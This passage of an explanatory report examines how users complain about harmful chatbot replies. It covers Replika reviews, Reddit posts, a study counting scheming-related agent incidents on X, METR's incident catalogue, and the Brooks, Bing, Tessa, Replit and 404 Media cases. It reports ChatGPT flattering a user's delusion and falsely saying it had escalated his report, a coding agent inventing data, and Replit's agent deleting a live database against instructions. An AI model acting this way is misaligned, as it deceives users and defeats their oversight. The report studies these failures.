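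None of these survey figures shows how many users have received a harmful or upsetting reply, or how many of those users reported it. Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of ChatGPT users can't show this either, because of how they recruited participants. The experiments measured persuasion, trust, time spent and willingness to use a chatbot, but not whether people reported replies to the company. To measure reporting, researchers would have to give people a chatbot with a working report button, have it produce a harmful reply under safe conditions, and count how many people press the button.

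## Complaints users post in public

Outsiders rarely see the reports and thumbs-down ratings that users send to a company, but anyone can read what users post in app stores, on forums and on social media. These posts serve as an informal reporting system, with no form to fill in and no staff required to reply. People post to get help, warn others, vent or entertain. Complaints spread if other people find them interesting, and they can reach journalists, regulators and other users.

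Researchers see a complaint only if someone posted it and the researchers' search found it. Public posts can therefore show that a fault exists, but not how many users encounter it.

### Reviews of a companion that ignored "stop"

In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi studied complaints about Replika, a companion app with more than 10 million registered users. They started with 154,315 English reviews from Google's app store, dating from September 2017 to October 2023. They discarded very short and very long reviews and used software to pick out 35,105 with a negative tone. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints that the chatbot had sexually harassed the user. Two people then read the flagged reviews and rejected 240, leaving 800.

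That is roughly one in 200 of the original reviews, and probably an undercount. The team dropped the long reviews to save on processing costs, and these may have included some of the most detailed complaints. Nobody read the reviews that GPT-3.5 did not select, except for a test sample.

Many users had objected to the chatbot before they complained about it in public. In 177 of the 800 reviews (22%), users described advances that continued despite their discomfort. They had told the chatbot "no" or "stop", downvoted its replies and tried to correct it, and some used the review to plead with the developers. In 85 reviews (11%), users described a safeguard failing. One user had set Replika to act as a brother "so it wouldn't hit on me", but it still did. Another said it kept pursuing a relationship "regardless of how often I downvote".

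User reviews can't show how often telling Replika to stop worked, because people whose chatbot obeyed had less reason to complain. Users' boundaries were persistently ignored in 22% of the harassment complaints, but Neuroscience News' *AI Companion Chatbots Linked to Rising Reports of Harassment and Harm*, a repost of a university press release, gives the figure as 22% of "users".

Razi suggests in the same release that the company trained Replika on its users' conversations without screening out harmful ones. Replika's chief executive had said that by August 2021 the app ran on a model adjusted using user feedback. If most of the people giving feedback enjoyed the flirting, their ratings could have outweighed those of users who didn't. This is a guess, since the researchers couldn't observe the training, but it would explain why downvoting achieved so little.

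Another explanation is commercial, because a company may not regard behaviour that earns it money as a fault. In 93 reviews, users said the chatbot had started a romantic or sexual exchange and then asked them to pay to continue. Some received a blurred photo followed by an advertisement for the premium plan.

### Screenshots of Replika

A screenshot lets other people judge the reply. In *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected six years of images from r/replika, a Reddit forum for the app's users. They extracted 35,390 conversation excerpts posted by 10,149 people. Two researchers labelled 2,000 excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. GPT-4o's labels agreed acceptably, but not closely, with the researchers' (kappa of 0.66).

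About 29% of the excerpts contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot.

| Type of behaviour | Share of harmful excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34% | Continues a sexual scene after the user types "STOP" |
| Relational transgression | 26% | Changes the subject when a user says their daughter was bullied |
| False or misleading information | 19% | Says the French Open is a golf tournament |
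| Verbal abuse and hate | 9% | Tells the user "You're a failure" |
| Self-inflicted harm | 7% | Encourages drug use, or responds lightly to a suicide plan |
| Privacy violations | 4% | Claims to have spied on someone with a hidden camera |

The 29% applies to conversations that people chose to post, and they are less likely to post dull ones. Users also staged some of the conversations. In one popular challenge, they gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. This crude form of safety testing can reveal a real weakness, but a violent reply in such a game is different from an unprompted one.

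Zhang and colleagues also classified Replika's role in the harm by who started it and how directly Replika took part. A "perpetrator" starts and carries out the harm itself, for example by insulting the user. An "instigator" introduces a harmful idea and encourages the user to act on it. A "facilitator" actively helps with something harmful that the user proposed, and an "enabler" only approves or fails to object.

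Users are most likely to complain when the chatbot is the perpetrator, because they are its target. They have much less reason to complain when it is an enabler. When one user praised the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, Replika replied that it loved him too. A user who meant the praise would probably be pleased with that reply. The exchange becomes public only if the user was testing the chatbot, or finds the exchange funny or shocking enough to share.

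### Trying to reform a biased companion

Some users post because they want help changing an AI companion's behaviour. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (Fan, Pei and colleagues, 2024) examined 77 posts about discriminatory remarks by AI companions, from seven platforms including Reddit, TikTok and China's Xiaohongshu. Misogyny was the most common subject, followed by bias against LGBTQ+ people. The researchers then interviewed 20 people who had posted complaints and tried to correct their companions. All had used such apps for more than six months, for at least five hours a week.

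| What they tried | People (of 20) | How well they felt it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Rewinding the conversation | 6 | The remarks often came back |
| Regenerating or rewriting the reply | 6 | The remarks often came back |
| Giving a low rating | 9 | One rating did little, but several might help |
| Reasoning with the companion | 11 | Could last, but took patience |
| Gentle persuasion | 6 | Could last, but took patience |
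| Expressing anger | 7 | Sometimes worked, sometimes left the user distressed |
| Changing the character's description | 8 | Fewer remarks, though old chats could still have an influence |
| Stepping outside the roleplay to object | At least 4 | A quick apology, but no lasting change |

These are users' impressions, and nobody tested the methods against each other, but the pattern fits how chatbots use context. Rewinding leaves in place whatever prompted the remark, such as a character description that calls the companion a playboy, while arguing adds an objection that can influence later replies.

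The same mechanism limits the effect of a user's corrections to one conversation. One participant said that a long, gentle conversation had made a companion less prejudiced, but that it made discriminatory remarks again when approached from a new account. Many participants believed their efforts had a wider effect. All 20 spoke of companions as something like babies, which bad users could corrupt and good users could teach. One gave low ratings partly to help other users. Ratings can do that if the company trains on them, but users have no way to check whether it does.

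Correcting a companion can also be painful. To rewind far enough, a user may have to erase months of shared history. One woman compared this to making a boyfriend forget their relationship because of something he said in anger. Another participant argued with a companion for several hours, failed to change its attitude and was left exhausted. Fan and colleagues warn that companies could use users' unpaid work to avoid their responsibilities. They also expect people with more technical knowledge or emotional resources to do more of this work.

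### What Reddit users complain about

Companion apps attract unusual complaints because people use them for intimacy. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers general-purpose chatbots instead, using a filtered set of 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen from November 2022 to June 2025.

A language model sorted the problems in these discussions using a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework lists seven qualities of trustworthy AI, such as safety, fairness and privacy. In a test on 200 entries, the model chose the right category 87% of the time.

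The largest category, "valid and reliable", covers wrong answers and inconsistent performance, and made up 61% of the problems for the average chatbot. Safety accounted for about 6% of all reported problems, fairness for 5% and privacy for 4%. Li and colleagues suggest that people mostly report what they notice immediately in daily use, such as a factual error or a service that stops working.

The mix of complaints also differed by chatbot. Compared with the others, ChatGPT had a larger share of complaints about safety and fairness, Gemini about privacy, and Claude about security and resilience, particularly outages and other disruptions. These shares can't be used to rank the chatbots by safety, because they also depend on how many other complaints each chatbot receives. If two chatbots each receive ten safety complaints, but one also receives 90 about wrong answers and the other receives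 40, safety makes up 10% of the first chatbot's complaints and 20% of the second's.

The sample also favours complaints that other people liked. The researchers collected top-ranking posts, and Reddit's rankings depend on users' votes. A common annoyance will attract more votes than a strange fault that only one person has seen.

Some users described problems that most people would miss. A programmer noticed that ChatGPT had suggested fixing one bug by switching off a security protection across an entire website, without mentioning the danger. A user with ADHD realised that chatbots had never questioned the user's belief that they couldn't do something, and had only helped them work around it. Another complained that ChatGPT "often encourages you to identify everyone else as the problem". So sycophancy produces some complaints, at least from people who have reflected on the advice.

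### Agents that disobey, as seen on X

The largest search for public complaints concerns agents and other chatbots that seem to deceive or defy their users. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project. The paper defines "scheming" as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what an AI system's users or developers intend. Most earlier evidence of scheming came from experiments.

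A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm (such as "deceive", "without permission" or "yikes"), and include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the rest, including the text in screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
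| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The paper refers to the 183,420 posts as transcripts, but the first screening kept any post that might be relevant. Fewer than one in 200 remained after scoring. A claim with no evidence scored 2. A post scored 5 only if it included clear evidence of behaviour that looked disobedient or covert, and an innocent explanation was less plausible. Opus was told to choose the lower score when unsure.

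Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum to qualify, and only 30 scored 7 or more. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents.

The researchers tested Opus on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. Opus agreed with the experts' joint score slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.77 against 0.70). This is encouraging, but the test posts were picked to include examples of each behaviour, whereas nearly all the posts in the real collection were irrelevant. If Opus wrongly gave a 5 to just one irrelevant post in a thousand, it would add about 180 false cases, a fifth of the 895.

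Merging duplicates was also difficult. Software grouped posts with similar descriptions, then combined groups in which the same product did the same kind of thing within 60 days. A final review covered every group of three or more posts. The paper describes this review as manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool.

The process reduced 112 posts about Summer Yue's email to one incident and correctly kept separate six occasions when Claude deleted different users' data. It did worse with five posts about Replit, a coding service. The paper counts them as five incidents, but describes one as a round-up of several agents' mistakes and two as later reports of events already on the list. A few errors like this hardly affect the total, but deciding which posts describe the same incident takes a lot of judgement.

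### Why the count rose

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether people were just talking about the subject more. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so more discussion can't explain most of the increase.

Wider use might explain the increase in incidents. OpenClaw and several more capable coding models came out during those five months. If five times as many people were running agents by March, incidents would have risen about fivefold even if each agent misbehaved no more often than before. The researchers measured discussion for their comparisons and had no figures for how many tasks people gave to agents. They acknowledge that wider use, more capable models and changes in reporting could all have contributed.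 A famous case such as Yue's may also have encouraged others to post their own.

Later counts suggest that growth slowed sharply or stopped for a time. The project, now called the Loss of Control Observatory, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published by the small website 0dev, gives the July count as 306 and the total by August as 1,664. The percentage increase it reports implies about 158 incidents in June.

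The July figure, which headlines reported as a surge, is roughly the same as the 319 incidents recorded in the month to 12 March. The original study estimated growth of 47% a month, which would have produced well over a thousand incidents by July. If the observatory did not change its method, the count fell by half in the spring and then recovered. Such swings could come from new products, news coverage or users' habits as easily as from a change in how models behave.

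Anyone can fake a screenshot, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that their scoring penalises jokes, promotions and implausible evidence, and that users can't doctor a conversation shared through a company's own link. They compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report side effects of medicines. No single account is certain, but many together can reveal a problem worth investigating. For uses that need more certainty, they suggest contacting the person who posted.

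The people who post on X are also a poor sample of users. They are more likely to work in technology, and many employees can't share what an agent did at work. The researchers reasonably conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, but this doesn't help explain the trend.

The meaning of "scheming" is a more serious difficulty. The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", so a post could qualify by showing disobedience or concealment alone. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood its instructions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that such explanations could account for many of the more harmful cases, and they found no catastrophic ones.

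Some of the evidence also comes from the agent's own account. In one incident, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault, invented data to support the claim, and later said it had done so "so you'd stop being angry". The invented data are evidence of misbehaviour, but the stated motive is much weaker evidence because, as Erdal's close readings showed, chatbots readily give whatever explanation a question calls for.

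These doubts matter a great deal for research on whether models scheme but less for user oversight, because an agent that deletes files against instructions has misbehaved whatever the cause, and in these cases a user noticed. The larger limitation here is that Opus, which scored the posts, had instructions to reject ordinary factual errors, posts without a transcript, and posts by people who seemed paranoid or believed the chatbot was conscious. Those exclusions make sense in a search for scheming, but they remove many of the people a sycophantic chatbot is most likely to harm.

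### What incident collections contain

Most public collections of AI incidents include a complaint only after someone else has noticed it. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, for example, draw heavily on news stories. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, this favours events that are new, emotional or deadly, and an incident can take months to appear. A user whose agent falsely reports that it finished a task is unlikely to make the news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected in the AI Incident Database.

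The number of entries in such a collection is also hard to interpret. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry, with an AI-written summary, about the observatory's entire July count. The monitor's earlier entry on Yue covers one person's inbox. A policymaker who counted each entry as one incident would learn very little about how often agents misbehave.

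*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, catalogues 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's share may be large only because it published more detail.

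METR grades each case by how far the agent overstepped and how much it tried to hide. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Public complaints can't be expected to reveal those five, because a user who is fooled doesn't know there is anything to complain about. METR still judges that routine monitoring could have caught every case, because no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs.

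Such a catalogue also has gaps. METR warns that there may have been much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Users' posts can reveal some of what companies don't disclose, though users never see some of the problems that company logs can reveal.

### When a crowd finds what a company missed

An algorithm audit is a systematic check of an automated system for bias, usually by experts. As Fan and colleagues explain, Shen and colleagues introduced the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for ordinary people detecting and examining such problems during normal use. DeVos and colleagues, who call it user-driven auditing, studied how people do this alone and in groups.

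During role-play on Character.AI, a chatbot called a user's character, a woman who walked with forearm crutches, a "low-value woman". The user posted about it on a Reddit forum for the service and asked who had taught the bots misogyny. The post drew 529 upvotes and 97 comments, in which people described similar experiences and suggested changing the settings or telling the developers. An audit can begin this way, with comments that give evidence of a recurring fault, but these comments couldn't establish the cause. The user suspected that the bots had learned the behavior from other users, which nobody outside the company could check.

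Crowds of users are better placed than a company's testers to find faults that appear only in situations the testers didn't think to try. They also include people who recognise a harm from experience, such as a transgender user whose companion chatbot calls them by the wrong gender. Some faults can be found only by comparing answers. For example, if a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than men, the advice may sound sensible to each person who receives it.

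Users have a harder time comparing results with a chatbot than with a product that behaves the same way for everyone. Chance, memory and character settings all affect a reply, so failing to reproduce someone else's result doesn't show that the complaint was false. Comparison is easier when a fault appears suddenly for many people at once, as GPT-4o's flattery did. Comparing results in public helps much less when the conversation is too private to post, when an employer forbids sharing it, or when everyone who encounters the fault enjoys it.

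Public complaints can also reveal a fault that the company has little wish to fix. Users had complained in reviews about Replika's sexual behaviour since its release in 2017. According to Namvarpour and colleagues, these complaints increased around September 2022, when the app began sending selfies, and peaked at about 3% of reviews that December, when it extended erotic selfies to male characters. Early in 2023, amid critical press coverage, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data. The company then restricted erotic roleplay, and harassment complaints fell sharply.

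The reviews had accurately reflected the product's behaviour, but the company acted only once journalists and a regulator were involved. Other users valued the feature and were upset to lose it. Zhang and colleagues report that the company restored it for selected users about a month later.

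## Cases followed from the bad answer to the company's response

Unlike counts of complaints, individual cases can show where a complaint stalls and why one company acts within a day while another takes months, if someone has recorded what happened after the chatbot's bad reply.

Famous cases are a biased sample, though. Nobody writes about the faults that support staff fix, and most complaints that a company ignores never become stories either. Suppose a company receives 1,000 serious complaints, resolves 900 and ignores 100, and five of the ignored users go to the press. Every published story would then describe a failure of the official channel, even though it resolved 90% of complaints.

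### Allan Brooks and his 50 reality checks

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting payments and private messages. Much of what is known about his attempts to report the chatbot's behaviour comes from *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

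DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes how the delusion grew. On 6 May, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi. It soon praised his remarks about numbers, and later called his ideas revolutionary. It wrote some real programs to test them on encryption, and when these made little progress, it falsely told him they had worked. It then urged him to warn the authorities. Brooks sent the US National Security Agency and other bodies messages that ChatGPT had drafted. He spent about 300 hours in the conversation over 21 days.

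He had doubts from the first night. About eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all. The *Amended Complaint* in his lawsuit against OpenAI (Marquez-Garrett, Bergman and colleagues, 2025) reproduces some of the replies. On 13 May, he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-play, and it assured him that he had cracked real encryption keys. On 19 May, he said his brother thought he had some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that this was discovery, not delusion, and offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother.

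Brooks checked often, but he asked the same system that had made the error, with the whole story still in its context. He also didn't know enough mathematics to judge the answers himself.

Brooks became more suspicious because only one of the experts he had contacted wrote back, a mathematician at a US agency who asked for proof. When ChatGPT still told him the work was sound, he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

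Gemini's advantage seems to have been that it started without the earlier conversation. When the Times gave Gemini and Claude excerpts from the middle of Brooks's conversation and asked them to continue it, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. The test used models without their usual consumer interfaces and fewer than 20 messages each time, so it only approximates what Brooks would have seen. Still, it suggests that a user who wants a second opinion should describe the claim from scratch instead of pasting in the conversation.

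### The report that ChatGPT never sent

By the night of 24 May, 18 days after the question about pi, Brooks knew the discovery was false. He told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to hear about the conversation immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When he asked whether this was true, it said his distressed language had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report. ChatGPT told him that it had submitted several flags and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

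ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew of no such ability, but he told Fortune that the claims were so convincing he wondered whether the company had added it since he left (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). An ordinary user would probably find it at least as hard to tell that the claims were false.

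A false claim of escalation is worse than the false claim about the boiler email because it can stop the user from reporting the fault by a route that works. The user also has no equivalent of a sent folder to check. Brooks asked for confirmation twice, and each time ChatGPT invented a more detailed answer. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April 2025 and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their own features and regularly testing whether they describe those features honestly.

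### What the support team replied

Brooks then emailed OpenAI's support team to report "a deeply troubling experience". He offered full transcripts and warned that other people might not get away in time. After an exchange with an automated screener, he received a message explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him.

He wrote back that he was reporting psychological harm, and asked for his case to go to the safety or legal team. In its next reply, the company explained that chatbots can invent things and encouraged him to press thumbs-down on bad responses. He sent more detail, including files of excerpts, and again got no response to the substance of his report.

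Adler writes that after several emails, Brooks had seen no sign that anyone with the power to change things had read his reports. But the Times and the lawsuit describe a later reply that appeared to come from a person. It acknowledged that the situation was serious and called it "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". None of these accounts includes how many days the reply took or whether the agent passed the case on.

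OpenAI might have been able to spot the problem without Brooks's help. Adler ran OpenAI's own tools for detecting unhealthy chatbot behaviour on one of Brooks's conversations, which contained more than 200 replies. They flagged 83% of the replies for excessive validation, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for telling Brooks how special he was. These figures would be more informative alongside the rates for ordinary friendly chats, since the tools may also flag a lot of harmless cheerfulness. The rate also varied between Brooks's conversations. But a conversation in which almost every reply triggers several warnings is at least worth a closer look. Adler told Fortune that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

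OpenAI had also received an earlier warning. In March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many puzzling emails, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times, quoted in the blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025). The senders said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues, and OpenAI's strategy chief said this put the behaviour "on our radar".

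These people were delighted and weren't complaining, but someone who received their emails found the messages odd. Even so, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Brooks's conversation about pi began about two months later.

### What changed after Brooks went public

Brooks also described his experience in a Reddit comment, which led the Times to contact him. The Times sent parts of the transcript to OpenAI and got answers from a spokesperson and the company's safety research lead. Brooks had already sent excerpts of the same conversation to OpenAI's support team, which had replied with advice about personalisation.

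In early August 2025, the week the Times published its article, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would get better at detecting distress and would suggest breaks during long sessions. It also released GPT-5 that week. OpenAI said the new model cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026.

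Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much Brooks's complaint contributed to any of this. The company was already working on sycophancy after the GPT-4o rollback, and it credits mental health experts for the later changes. In its statement to Fortune about Adler's findings, OpenAI mentioned professional help, safeguards and breaks, but not the false claims of escalation.

The publicity had a clearer effect on other users. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man named James who still believed he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across the Times article. A few paragraphs in, he realised that the same thing had happened to him. Chad Nicholls, an Ohio man with a background in coding, had spent six months developing a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT's encouragement when he saw a television report about Brooks. Like Brooks, he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was real and been told yes.

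Someone else's story helped these men when their own questions to the chatbot had not. Brooks and James now help moderate a support group. CBS News reports that this group and a sister group for friends and relatives together have over 300 members.

Brooks is suing for damages and a court order requiring safeguards. He also makes claims that the court has yet to test, including that ChatGPT caused his delusions. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages for the Times saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and noted that Brooks had been using cannabis, but Brooks's therapist did not think he had been psychotic.

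In February 2026, a California judge grouped the suit with others against OpenAI (Murphy, 2026, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). The cases will go through pretrial proceedings together in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations representing Brooks. In August, another judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* treats whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible as an open question.

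### Bing Chat and the five-turn limit

Microsoft responded much faster when its own chatbot misbehaved in long conversations. It opened Bing Chat to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Within days, some were posting screenshots of the chatbot insulting them, arguing about what year it was and making threats. The fault was obvious, and users posted it partly because it was so strange. On 16 February, Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, described a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

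The day before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft acknowledged on its Bing blog that chats of 15 or more questions could lead the chatbot to respond in an unintended tone. On 17 February, ten days after the launch, it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day. Roose's column may have hastened the decision, but Microsoft had evidently already noticed the problem from the earlier posts or its own data.

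The limit, which user feedback had helped to bring in, regularly cleared the context so that a conversation had less time to drift. It also interrupted people whose conversations were going well. Many users asked for longer chats, and partly in response Microsoft raised the limit to six turns on 21 February, with further increases later.

A user complained about an earlier test version of Bing Chat on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022. The user wrote that the chatbot was rude and included a transcript in which it said that nobody would listen to a report about it. ChatGPT told Brooks the opposite two and a half years later, but neither chatbot had information about what would happen to a report. Bing Chat launched with much the same fault, so the forum post either didn't reach the right people or didn't persuade them.

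Brooks exchanged more than 5,000 messages and replies with ChatGPT about his discovery. Under Bing's original limit, that would have taken around 1,000 separate chats. Such a limit would have protected him less than the number of chats suggests, because ChatGPT could by then draw on earlier chats in new ones.

### Tessa's dieting advice

Tessa was a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered on its website to help prevent eating disorders. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, asked it for help. It advised her to count calories, weigh herself weekly and eat several hundred fewer calories a day than she burned. Such advice is common in weight-loss programmes but can be dangerous for people with eating disorders.

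Maxwell recognised the danger at once and posted about it on Instagram on 29 May. A NEDA official publicly called her account a lie, but deleted the comment after Maxwell sent screenshots. A psychologist who tried the chatbot, Tessa, got similar advice and posted screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May.

Researchers had designed Tessa to give scripted answers, but the company that ran it had since added generative AI, which composes new replies. NEDA's chief executive said the association had not known about the change. The complaint therefore revealed both a bad reply and a change to the product NEDA was offering.

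Maxwell wrote that if she had found Tessa while she was ill, she would not have got help for her disorder. NEDA depended on a user who had recovered enough to see the fault.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor with a large following, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies.

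Lemkin noticed soon afterwards and questioned the agent, which admitted deleting the data and said it had "panicked". It also told him that he could not restore the database, but he tried anyway and succeeded. As with the agents' explanations in earlier cases, the agent's account was unreliable evidence of the cause and the remedy. If Lemkin had believed that the database could not be restored, he would have given up data he could recover.

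Lemkin described the incident in a series of posts on X. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, saw them on Friday 18 July and contacted him that morning. By Sunday, Masad had announced that Replit was beginning to separate development databases from those used by live apps. He also promised a refund for Lemkin, an investigation, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

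Separating the databases helps other customers because it doesn't depend on an agent following an instruction. Lemkin had already given one, and the agent had ignored it. OpenClaw's longer list of stop phrases was a narrower fix because it still relied on the user's exact wording.

### When ChatGPT sends the complaint to a newsroom

In October 2026, journalists at the technology news site 404 Media worked out that a chatbot was leading strangers to email them about broken phones and suspended accounts. *ChatGPT Says 404 Media Is Tech Support for Huge Corporations* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the site had received dozens of apparently AI-written tips over several months. About two weeks before the article, the staff began asking senders how they had found the site. All the answers pointed to a chatbot, which in many cases had also written the email.

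One sender was a man in Russia who had lost 13 years of photos when Instagram banned his account. He asked ChatGPT whether he could email Meta, Instagram's owner. ChatGPT said this was probably impossible and later suggested contacting journalists. It gave him Koebler's address and wrote the email in English. Another person wrote to 404 Media and at least six other news organisations about an iPhone that could not connect to Verizon's network.

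These users saw nothing wrong with ChatGPT's advice. The people who received their tips noticed the problem, but they could not correct ChatGPT or rate its replies because they were not in the conversations. Koebler says some of the tips were or could be of real public concern, so the advice was not always bad. The advice misled people when it presented a routine fault as a matter for investigative reporters, who could not repair it.

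At least one email was about ChatGPT itself. A Texas entrepreneur complained that his ChatGPT assistant, "Captain NORBERTA", was unreliable and that he had to spend time double-checking its work. Captain NORBERTA wrote the complaint, which came with three PDFs, including a press release and a "verified evidence appendix". A complaint like this is hard to assess because the evidence comes from the product the user says is unreliable.

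Koebler's article has had no reported effect on ChatGPT. Four days after the article appeared, *Behind the Blog* (Cole, Koebler and Cox, 2026) reported that many more such emails had arrived and that some of the chats suggested contacting lawyers and academic researchers. Nobody knows how common these referrals are. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026) notes that the journalists reviewed only a small number of conversations.

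### Which complaints moved a company

| Case | Who complained, and where | Time to a known change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Early users and a columnist, in public | 10 days after launch | Microsoft limited the length of chats |
| Tessa | An activist, on Instagram | 1 day | NEDA withdrew the chatbot |
| Replit | A well-known investor, on X | A few days | Replit began separating live databases |
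| Allan Brooks | A user, to support and then in public | About 10 weeks | OpenAI announced break reminders and other changes, not necessarily because of him |
| 404 Media | Journalists, in an article | None reported | More emails arrived |

The three fastest responses all followed public complaints, but the problems also had simple remedies. NEDA could switch Tessa off, Microsoft could set a limit, and Replit could restrict what its agent could reach. OpenAI had no equally simple way to stop a model from gradually agreeing with a delusion, so it might have been slow even if Brooks's first complaint had been public. 404 Media's article reached a wide audience but drew no known response, so publicity alone was not always enough.

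The complainant's standing probably helped in some cases. Lemkin heard from the chief executive the morning after he lost a database, and few customers would get such a message. Maxwell was much less prominent, and NEDA initially dismissed her. She had screenshots and a psychologist reproduced the fault, which seems to have mattered more than her standing.

Brooks also had strong evidence, and his case comes closest to a direct comparison between reporting routes. The same company received parts of the same conversation from a customer and from a newspaper, and only the newspaper promptly got an answer from someone responsible for safety. The comparison is imperfect because the newspaper wrote later and was about to publish. But if the support team had recognised what it was reading, it could have put Brooks in touch with the same people in May.

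Going to the press can't replace that kind of support for most users. Reporters can follow up only a few of the complaints they receive, and they have to find those few first. If chatbots keep writing polished pleas about phone service, reporters will have a harder time picking out the next message from someone like Brooks.

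## Where reports go and what the law requires

A user who wants someone to review a bad reply usually has to ask the company that runs the chatbot. Some laws require companies to accept reports, and some let people complain to an authority. Most of these laws cover only illegal content or severe harm, so they don't apply to most bad replies.

### Reporting a reply to the company

The table combines help pages from OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, and a third-party tutorial, Guideflow's *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*.

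| Chatbot | Steps under the reply | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Thumbs-down, "Select an issue", "Safety or Legal concern", further prompts | Web form, support chat |
| Claude | Thumbs-down, choose a type of issue, add details | Safety email address, web form |
| Gemini | "Bad response", then an optional reason (such as "Offensive / Unsafe") and comment | "Report a problem" in the help menu, "Report legal issue" under the reply |

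These routes take only a few steps, but users have to know that the rating button is also how they report a dangerous reply. Some users have fewer options. The owner of a workplace account can switch ratings off for everyone in the organisation, according to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*. Google does not let people with school accounts, or some work accounts, add a comment to a rating.

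Users can submit almost any complaint through the rating forms, including one that Claude falsely claimed to have sent an email. Anthropic invites reports of any output that may be "inaccurate, biased or harmful" in its usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. OpenAI's web form (*Report Content*) is narrower and covers illegal content and violations of the company's policies, which are largely rules for users.

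OpenAI's remedies also suit material people post better than replies the model writes. *Transparency & content moderation* lists restricting accounts, warning users, limiting custom chatbots and removing forum posts. None of these stops ChatGPT from giving the next person the same dangerous advice. One remedy does affect ChatGPT's answers, since OpenAI may filter out an unreliable website as a source if someone reports it.

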